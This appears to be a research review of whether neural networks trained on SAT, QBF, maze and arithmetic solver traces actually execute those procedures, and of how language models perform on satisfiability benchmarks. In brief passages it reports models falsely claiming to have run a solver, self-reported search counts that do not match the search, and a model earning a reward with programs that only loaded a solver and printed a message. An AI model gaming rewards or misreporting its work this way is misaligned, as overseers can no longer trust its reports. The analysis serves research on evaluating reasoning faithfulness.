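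For Sudoku, the researchers then removed the history altogether. The network applies the rules, makes one guess and applies the rules again. If that doesn't solve the puzzle, it starts over without memory of what it tried. This solved 99.8% of the puzzles, more than full depth-first search. One reason may be that the training text contains only successful guesses, whereas full search transcripts also train the network to write the failed ones.

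Because the attempts are independent, their expected number is easy to calculate. If S is the set of backdoors and the network guesses move i with probability pᵢ, it needs on average

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i\in S}p_i}$$

attempts. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the network to minimize the logarithm of this number. Their earlier loss, which rewards an even spread over all valid moves, is a poor substitute. Suppose there are two backdoors. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 lead to a solution after 1.1 attempts on average, and 0.3 and 0.3 after 1.7. The earlier loss is 4.7 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so it favours the slower network. In the experiment, the new loss brought the median down from 2.2 guesses to 1.5. Guessing correct values for random cells, without knowing which cells are backdoors, takes 2.3.

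This works because every Sudoku puzzle has a solution and nearly always a backdoor. On an unsatisfiable formula, such a search would never end.

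## Does a correct trace show that the procedure was carried out?

When a network writes a DPLL trace without a single illegal step, it is tempting to conclude that it has run DPLL. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Every written step is one that the procedure allows in the current search state.
2. The network works out its later steps and its verdict from the steps it has already written.
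3. Apart from the formula, nothing else influences them.
4. The network would do the same on larger formulas and in longer searches than any in its training.

A correct trace directly supports only the first premise. Each premise has its own test.

A program checks that a trace is legal by replaying it, as in the work of Pan and colleagues and in the replayed Go proofs. A legal refutation is valuable whatever produced it, because it proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. A network can hardly write a legal refutation of a new formula without computing somewhere which clause fails in each branch.

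We can test whether a network relies on its written steps by changing one and looking at what follows. The sentence ∀x1∀x2∃x3 F is false only because of the case where x1 and x2 are both true. Suppose a network has just written `false` for that case and we overwrite it with `true`. If the network relies on its text, it will go through the other cases and end with `true`, but if it got its answer straight from the formula, it will still end with `false`.

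A network is invariant if its output stays the same under changes that the procedure ignores, such as reordering the clauses or reaching the same search state by a different path. The transplant test measured this, and the ordinary network often failed it. Phua and colleagues also inserted unrelated steps between the formula and the current state, but this never changed the masked network's preferred action.

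The test of new sizes is length generalization, where the networks of Pan and colleagues failed.

Most experiments on SAT and QBF have tested whether the steps in a trace are legal or whether the model handles problems of new sizes. Nobody seems to have edited a solver trace to test whether the model's later output depends on it, even though results from other problems give most reason to doubt this dependence.

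### Mazes solved with the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30×30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always expands the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. A trace lists every cell that A* adds to its candidates and every cell it expands, with coordinates and both distances, and ends with the path.

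The researchers then shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but came with the trace of an unrelated maze. A network trained on this text writes a well-formed search of some other maze, followed by a path through the given one. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which the path was correct:

| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free mazes | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
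|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no trace | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes and far better on caves and random walls. A second training run with random walls gave the same ordering. So a large accuracy gain from traces, here from 10% to 80%, does not prove that a network follows the algorithm in them.

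How the swapped traces help is less clear. They give the network thousands of extra positions at which to compute and thousands of extra tokens to learn from, all about cells and their neighbours. Training a network on meaningless filler of the same length would separate these two effects, but the comparison doesn't include such a network. Part of the swapped network's advantage on unfamiliar mazes may be that its traces are malformed less often. Over all test mazes, 36% of the traces from the loop-free network trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 10% from its swapped counterpart.

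The experiment also doesn't show that a network trained on *correct* traces ignores them. A swapped trace contains no information about the maze, so training on swapped traces doesn't reward a network for using them. When the network trained on correct traces found a correct path through an ordinary loop-free maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. More worryingly, even when every search step in its trace was legal and the search reached the goal, the network's final path differed from the one the search had found in about one case in six, so its answer did not follow from the steps in those cases.

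Further training can weaken the link between a correct answer and a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others. I'm inclined to read them differently, because on mazes with long corridors the model scored 78.2% without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones.

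 Here the swapped traces gave no benefit over having no trace, and the correct ones clearly did.

### Swapped traces in arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap on program-generated school word problems. Each step of a trace defines one quantity and computes it from earlier ones, modulo 23, and a checker compares every step with the problem. The networks had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. In the "shuffled" rows, the tokens in the first 10% or 30% of the steps appear in random order.

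| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A program that always answers 0 would score about 15%, so swapped traces are almost useless on long problems. At every level shown, accuracy is slightly lower with swapped traces than with no trace. The 81.7% for swapped traces in the first column comes from short problems, which the network can solve without help.

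Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on mazes because the unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but the same grid size, while an arithmetic problem with more operations needs more steps that build on one another. DPLL's steps also build on one another, since each propagation depends on earlier guesses and consequences.

No trace from the networks trained on shuffled traces passes the checker, yet with 10% shuffled they are as accurate as networks trained on correct traces. The tokens of the scrambled steps are still present, so the network may be able to use them without a readable derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes viewing reasoning tokens as carriers of a computation's state, whose function need not match their meaning as English. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and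 symbols from arithmetic traces had little effect.

Even after training on correct traces, the network sometimes gave a correct answer with an invalid trace. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Of the 750 such answers at 23 operations, 352 had a trace that didn't parse. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but the result was still right, typically because the two quantities happened to be equal. In 119, the network later multiplied a wrong value by zero. Rejecting a trace when the two quantities are equal is strict, but the network has still taken a number from the wrong place, which would give a wrong answer on a problem where they differ.

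### Trace length and difficulty

A network that really searches should write more when the search is harder. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network trained on correct A* traces of loop-free mazes. The network solved five of 100 grids without walls, where the path is obvious. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

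Valmeekam and colleagues compared the lengths of the network's traces with those of the A* traces. On new mazes like those in training, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the network's trace lengths ranked the mazes by difficulty almost exactly as A*'s did. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, which a few extremely long traces could explain. On mazes with random walls, both correlations were 0.02.

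Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the match on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall. The first conclusion fits the results well. Recall is harder to establish, because a network that had learned to run A* only on familiar mazes would produce the same pattern. This network solved none of the mazes with random walls, so its trace lengths there show how it behaves when it fails, not how it produces valid traces.

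For A*, trace length adds some information to the legality check. The checker doesn't report errors in the order in which the network expands cells, so a wasteful search could pass as valid. The length correlation of 0.98 makes that unlikely on familiar mazes. For DPLL, a trace longer or shorter than the reference solver's would not by itself be a fault, because DPLL allows any choice of variable.

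### When an answer survives without its chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain when a network can do without its chain of thought. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, however many it performs side by side. To do more, the network has to write a token and read it back. The "ceiling" of a task is the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach. If we replace the chain by something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a repetition of the question, only a fixed number of useful passes remains. Therefore

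$$\text{accuracy after replacement} \le \text{ceiling of the task}.$$

This holds however the network was trained. Filler tokens add room for parallel work but no further sequential steps.

The main test was to multiply a list of elements from A₅, a group of 60 permutations in which the order of multiplication matters. Small transformers that wrote down the chain of intermediate products were always right, even with 128 elements. Without the chain, the best possible accuracy on long lists is chance, or 1.67%. When He and colleagues erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Networks without a chain could compute the product of about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

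By contrast, order doesn't matter when adding numbers modulo 60. The ceiling for this task is 100%, and a network trained without a chain solved lists of 128 numbers. But the accuracy of a network trained with a chain fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain, so a network can depend on steps that the task doesn't require. The swapped mazes show that a network can learn to find paths without a meaningful trace, but a network trained on correct traces may still need its own.

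Erasing the trace is an imperfect test, because an empty or meaningless trace is unfamiliar input and could cause errors for that reason alone. A real trace from another problem looks more like normal input. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing language models' traces with ones of similar length from other questions lowered the average probability of the original answer in every model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports that supplied reasoning clearly affects the answer.

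Where we intervene in the trace also matters. He et al. cut short the chains of Qwen3-32B on problems from a mathematics competition. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain left, the model solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems. The remaining text already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. In a DPLL trace for F, the last attempt contains a satisfying assignment. If we deleted everything before that attempt once it was written, the network could still read off the verdict, so the deletion would not show whether the network had used the earlier text to reach the assignment.

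### The missing control on SAT and QBF

On SAT with ten variables, a network that Yang and colleagues trained to give only verdicts scored 51%, while PENCIL scored 100%. The written tokens must therefore help, either during training or when the network solves a formula. They could store the search state, allow extra computation that has little to do with their content, or only make training easier.

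Training two more networks would largely settle why solver traces help. One would be trained with meaningless filler as long as the traces, and the other with traces from other formulas. If filler worked as well as real traces, the content of the traces would be unnecessary. If only the traces from other formulas worked as well, the benefit would probably come from learning on solver text. If neither helped, the network would need steps specific to the formula it is solving. Nobody appears to have run either control on SAT or QBF.

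Unsatisfiable formulas tend to have longer traces, so filler exactly as long as each trace would reveal the verdict. The filler's length should depend only on the number of variables. Traces swapped in from other formulas should come from formulas of the same size, with the original verdict removed and the correct one added after the trace.

Filler could work on small formulas. Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments, and a transformer could in principle test a different one at each of 1,024 filler positions, then check whether any satisfies the formula. The hand-built network of Pan and colleagues already checks all clauses at once. Twenty variables would require about a million positions. QBF is less suited to this method, because the network would also have to combine the results quantifier by quantifier. The theorem about ceilings doesn't settle whether filler works at ten variables,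 since it concerns inputs that grow without limit.

Training may not find such a solution. According to the survey of earlier work in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), small transformers learn to use filler only when their training includes worked steps that can run in parallel. Some large models benefit from filler without special training. For example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%.

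Testing whether the verdict depends on intermediate results would take less compute, because it needs no new training. One could overwrite a returned `false` with `true` in a trace from the trained PENCIL network for QBF and see whether the verdict changes as the quantifiers require. The network could still recompute the branch from the formula, but it wasn't trained to check returned results.

### A network that runs SAT programs

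In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to execute programs in MicroPy, a small language invented for the purpose. The network's training included no SAT solver, but they then gave it one among the programs to run.

The network's input contains the program's definitions, the current values of its variables, any changes to stored data, and unfinished calls. The network writes only the next small step. For example, it may look up the value of `x` or replace `If(test, a, b)` with `a` once `test` has evaluated to true. PENCIL's erasing rule then replaces the finished text with the result, and the network continues from there.

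The solver program sets the first variable to true and calls itself on the rest. If that fails, it undoes the changes and tries false. It checks the clauses only when every variable has a value. It does no unit propagation, so it simply searches through the assignments and stops at the first solution.

The network, which has 59.5 million parameters, was trained on randomly generated programs that ran for at most 128 steps. The 180 SAT-solving tests had 2 to 4 variables and 1 to 6 clauses, and took between 188 and 5,020 steps, up to 39 times the training limit. The network predicted every token correctly in all 172,251 steps. It also made no mistakes on 36 runs of a program that checks a given assignment, or on programs that copy, flip, add and multiply binary numbers. As in the exact-trace test on Go, the researchers supplied the correct input at every step, which makes no difference when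 the network makes no mistakes.

This is better evidence of execution than a correct DPLL trace from a network trained on DPLL. The same weights search for an assignment or multiply two numbers depending on the program in the input, so the program clearly governs what the network writes. The runs were also much longer than those in training. Guessing the SAT verdict, which might be easy with so few clauses, would not produce thousands of correct intermediate steps.

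The individual steps resembled the training data more than the whole runs did. Each input for the SAT solver had at most 2,091 tokens, well within the 4,096-token training window, and Xu and colleagues designed their generator to cover every kind of operation. When they left gaps in the training data, the networks made errors on the missing cases. One network's training data included no functions without arguments. On a program that used one, the network made seven wrong predictions in 3,544 steps, all at calls to such a function, and the run failed. Another network had to copy a list of 52 changes, longer than any it had written in training, and replaced one object's name with another. Neither error occurred after training that included such cases.

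The formulas are also tiny. An exhaustive search over ten variables has 64 times as many assignments as a search over four, and would take more than 300,000 steps. Even a perfect score on 172,251 steps is statistically compatible with an error rate of one in 57,000, which would produce about five errors in a search of that length.

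## Language models given satisfiability problems without solver traces

General-purpose language models can attempt the same problems given only the formula and an instruction, whereas the networks discussed so far learned from traces or verdicts that researchers had made for the experiment. In 2025 Wei and colleagues tested 22 of these language models on SATBench, a set of story puzzles that Yang, Srebro and Li later used to fine-tune their recursive model. The best models did well, but many scored close to the guessing rate on the hard puzzles, and their mistakes were often very one-sided.

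### From a formula to a story

SATBench has 2,100 puzzles. For each one, a program samples a formula, and the language model GPT-4o invents a setting in which every variable is an independent yes-or-no decision. In one example Alice, Bob and Carol each decide whether to play jazz and whether to play rock, which gives six variables. GPT-4o then turns each clause into a condition:

- Carol plays rock.
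- Bob doesn't play jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice doesn't play jazz.
- Carol doesn't play rock, or Bob plays jazz.

The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together, and here they can't. The first and fourth together imply that Bob plays jazz, the second then implies that Alice plays it too, and the third rules that out. Unit propagation alone finds this contradiction, without guessing.

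Each puzzle had to pass two checks. In the first, GPT-4o compared the puzzle's conditions with the formula's clauses. In the second, a language model translated the story back into a formula, and a SAT solver tested whether the new formula and the original were either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. The second check misses any mistranslated clause that doesn't change satisfiability. In a sample of 100 puzzles, human reviewers found every setting sound and 97% of the translations exact.

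Difficulty rises with the number of clauses, and the hard puzzles have up to 50. The number of variables is a weaker guide to difficulty, because a puzzle can include variables that no clause mentions. In the example, only three of the six variables matter.

### Grading the reasoning

SATBench also uses GPT-4o to grade the explanation, but only when the verdict is right. If the puzzle is satisfiable, GPT-4o extracts an assignment from the explanation and tests it against every clause. If the puzzle is unsatisfiable, GPT-4o compares the explanation with an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be true together.

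Models often answered "satisfiable" without having a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but the judge accepted its reasoning on only 46.1%. The gap was smaller on unsatisfiable puzzles, at 66.4% and 61.1%. For o4-mini, the most accurate model, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2% on satisfiable puzzles and 83.6% and 74.1% on unsatisfiable ones.

The comparison is stricter for satisfiable formulas, where an assignment has to satisfy every clause, than for unsatisfiable ones, where an explanation only has to reflect the cause of the contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the judge's grades, and its main error was to miss part of an assignment and reject sound reasoning. This error rate is too small to explain the 37-point gap. Still, the judge is a much weaker check than the program Pan and colleagues used to test every step of a DPLL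 trace.

### A habit of answering "satisfiable"

The verdicts on hard puzzles show the same bias. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the 2025 models:

| Model | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5 | 17.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
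| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 89.4 |

GPT-4o averages 50% on hard puzzles. Suppose a model answers "satisfiable" with probability s, whatever the puzzle. Its accuracy on a balanced test is

$$\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12(1-s)=\tfrac12,$$

so an average of 50% is compatible with any habit at all. GPT-4o's two scores add up to exactly 100, which means that it answered "satisfiable" to 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles and to 81.1% of the unsatisfiable ones. Its verdicts on hard puzzles contained no information about the puzzles.

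Unsatisfiable formulas are the better test of search for models that tend to answer "satisfiable", because justifying an answer of "unsatisfiable" requires ruling out every assignment. A correct "satisfiable" can come from that tendency or from a lucky assignment. Accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas still needs to be read alongside accuracy on satisfiable ones, because a model can also tend to answer "unsatisfiable", as NeuroSAT did.

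Models can also fail at refutations that need little search. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) used formulas with two literals per clause, which a fast algorithm can decide. In one set, a chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation and back, so every formula is unsatisfiable. Qwen3-Next got all of them right at 5 clauses and 77% at 100. GPT-OSS fell from 92% to 40%, and two of the seven models got none right at 100 clauses. Following such a chain requires no guesses, so these failures have a simpler cause than search, such as losing track of a long chain or falling back on a default answer.

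*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that language models are good at finding small, local contradictions but struggle with contradictions that involve many clauses at once, such as those in Tseitin formulas. Each constraint in a Tseitin formula fixes whether an even or an odd number of certain variables is true, and the contradiction appears only when all the constraints are added up. Exact solvers also struggle with some Tseitin formulas, because the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas are exponentially long.

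### Scoring pairs of formulas

A stricter score can expose the habit directly. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, paired each unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single small edit, usually the sign or identity of one literal. A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. If r_S and r_U are its accuracies on the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, the share of pairs it gets right satisfies

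$$\max(0,\,r_S+r_U-1)\;\le\;\text{pair score}\;\le\;\min(r_S,r_U).$$

A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0 on pairs, although its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Tossing a coin for each formula scores 25%.

At 25 variables and above, nearly all the models had an ordinary accuracy of about 50%, and those without special training for reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of the pairs right. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. There were 70 pairs per size, so at most about 14 pairs were complete, which makes the 35% very rough. The study appeared in May 2026 but tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

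The researchers also translated the formulas into vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of nodes in a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. On the 25-variable pairs, GPT-5's score dropped from 79% to around 27%. Part of the drop may be due to the size of the graphs, since the usual translation creates two nodes per variable and three per clause, or more than 300 nodes for these formulas.

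### Language models across the phase transition

Random 3-SAT formulas take classical solvers the most time near the transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models also struggle there. It used about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11, written as lists of numbers or as a story about ordering food for people with different tastes. In the main test, a model had to produce a satisfying assignment or state that none exists.

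All the models did worst near the transition, where the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to roughly 10%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, did better on these hard formulas than the others did on easy ones. The others also scored higher on formulas with many solutions, as expected if they were partly guessing, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

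R1's text often resembles DPLL. In the examples that Hazra and colleagues annotated by hand, R1 guesses values, propagates forced literals and backtracks, while GPT-4o assigns values greedily and never backtracks. R1's errors resemble those of the trained networks. It sometimes loses track of the search state after backtracking and treats a variable it has just unset as still set. It also sometimes overlooks a clause or stops before trying every branch.

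Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. The results make that plausible, but a few annotated examples can't show how often its steps are legal, and the experiment didn't test whether its answers depend on those steps. R1 accurately recognized satisfiable formulas when asked only whether a solution exists, but it often failed to find a satisfying assignment.

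Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with 75 variables. Most models kept answering "satisfiable" at ratios where almost no formulas are satisfiable. Only GPT-5 roughly followed the transition, though its share of "satisfiable" answers fell too late and too gradually. The prompt also asked the models how many guesses and backtracks they had made. An exact solver makes the most guesses near the transition, but the models' reported counts did not peak there, so a model's account of its search is poor evidence that it searched.

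### Rewards from a checker

R1 learned partly by reinforcement learning, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that this explains its lead. For SAT, a short program can supply the reward, because checking an assignment is easy. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, in this way, without solver traces. The model writes several answers for each formula, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the assignment is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with a small bonus for the right format. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable.

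The training formulas had 3 to 8 variables, and the test formulas had up to 16. The model learned to write longer chains of thought, and its accuracy also improved on formulas with more than 8 variables. Some length generalization is therefore possible without solver traces, although even the largest of these formulas are small.

A model trained on formulas in mathematical symbols hardly improved on the same task when the problems were written in DIMACS, the plain number format that Pan and colleagues used, or as stories. Training on MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, also helped the model find satisfying assignments, but training on satisfying assignments didn't help with MaxSAT.

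Neither task rewards the model for proving that no solution exists. A model could easily get a reward for answering "unsatisfiable" by guessing, so training it to prove unsatisfiability would require a way to check the proof. The rules that Pan and colleagues used to check their DPLL traces could do this, but Zhao and colleagues did not reward any of the three models they trained for such proofs.

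Zhao and colleagues also report that when a problem is too hard, untrained models often claim to have run a solver they had no access to, or invent a shortcut. On the hardest problems of two kinds, o3-mini's answers became shorter.

### SAT in 2026, with and without a solver

The 2025 scores on SATBench are out of date. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.0% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 on 525 of the puzzles. If half of the puzzles are satisfiable, a model that scores 93% must get at least 86% of each kind right, so a habit of favoring one answer can't explain the score. Sun and Meel don't break the scores down by difficulty or state whether the models could run code. Stronger models have come out since, but their SATBench scores don't seem to have been published.

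The main experiment clearly uses tools. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to write a short program that passes the puzzle to an exact solver. The model learned first from 1,260 worked examples of such programs and then from rewards on other SATBench puzzles. It reached 97.2%, compared with 83.5% for the same model trained to use tools without special encouragement to call a solver. Without the worked examples, it reached only 54.9%. The model therefore learned to copy programs that call a solver rather than the solver's steps.

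The model translates the puzzle into a formula, and the solver does the searching. The model can still give a right answer after writing a wrong formula. One part of the reward checks that the formula in the program is equivalent to the puzzle's formula. When Sun and Meel removed this part, accuracy was still 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas were equivalent. On at least one puzzle in ten, then, the model gave the right verdict without passing the solver an equivalent formula. Some of its programs only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the bonus for a working tool call.

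### No published results on QBF

There seems to be no published result for any 2026 language model on QBF, with or without tools. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) describes the latest comparison of dedicated QBF solvers, and others can use its test formulas. How well language models evaluate quantified formulas is unknown, except for networks trained for the purpose, such as PENCIL.

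The nearest test is *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of 2,880 problems in monadic first-order logic. Its quantifiers range over objects that have or lack certain properties, rather than truth values. Accuracy dropped by 9% for Qwen3.5-27B and by 13% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 between the simplest problems and the most complex. Most models did worse on conclusions that were false or undecidable from the premises than on true ones. Success on these problems doesn't show that a model can handle the alternating choices of a QBF.

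A good QBF test would be easy to build from pairs such as ∃x1∀x2∃x3 F and ∀x1∀x2∃x3 F, where changing one quantifier changes whether the formula is true. A model that uses only the clauses would give both formulas the same answer, so it would get no credit if scoring required both answers to be correct.

### Choosing where an exact solver splits a formula

As Hazra and colleagues point out, classical solvers handle thousands of variables with perfect accuracy, and industrial formulas can be larger still. So nobody needs a neural network to decide a formula with 10 or 50 variables. Training a network to imitate a solver is useful for what we can learn about networks.

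Size isn't the only source of difficulty, though, and exact solvers still depend on good choices. Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to pick variables for the cube-and-conquer method. This method splits a formula into two, one for each value of the chosen variable. A CDCL solver works on each part for up to five seconds, and the method splits any unsolved part again. On F, splitting on x1 would leave no clauses on one side and three short ones on the other. The language model only picks the variable, so a bad choice just makes solving slower, as with the graph network that guided CADET.

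The model first learned from 4,332 choices made by a larger language model. It then learned from pairs of better and worse choices, which the researchers found by trying out splits and running a solver briefly on the results. Each side of a split gets a rating R between 0 and 1. The rating is high if the split simplifies the formula a lot and the solver then needs few guesses and meets few conflicts. The score of the whole split is

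$$R_1R_2+R_1+R_2.$$

The product favours balanced splits. Ratings of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 1.09.

The test used 100 formulas from SAT competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes each. None had more than 600 variables or 1,000 clauses, yet a standard CDCL solver left 34 of them unsolved after 24 hours. The table shows how many formulas each method solved:

| What picks the variable | First attempt | Average of five attempts | At least once in five |
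|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written rule | 52 | 51.6 | 53 |
| Trained 4B model | 46 | 47.4 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 46.8 | 50 |
| The 4B model before training | 40 | 42.8 | 46 |

The hand-written rule is clearly better in a single attempt. The trained model catches up over five attempts because its choices vary more, so different attempts solve different formulas. The five-attempt comparison somewhat favors the model, because the rule makes nearly the same choices every time, and someone with time for five attempts could run five different rules instead.

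The model therefore adds little. Over five attempts, it solved two formulas that the best rule missed but missed two that the rule solved. Erata and colleagues found that a second attempt with the trained model gained only marginally more than one with random choices, which weakens the obvious case for combining the two methods. The model's context window is also too short for larger formulas, where cube-and-conquer is most valuable.
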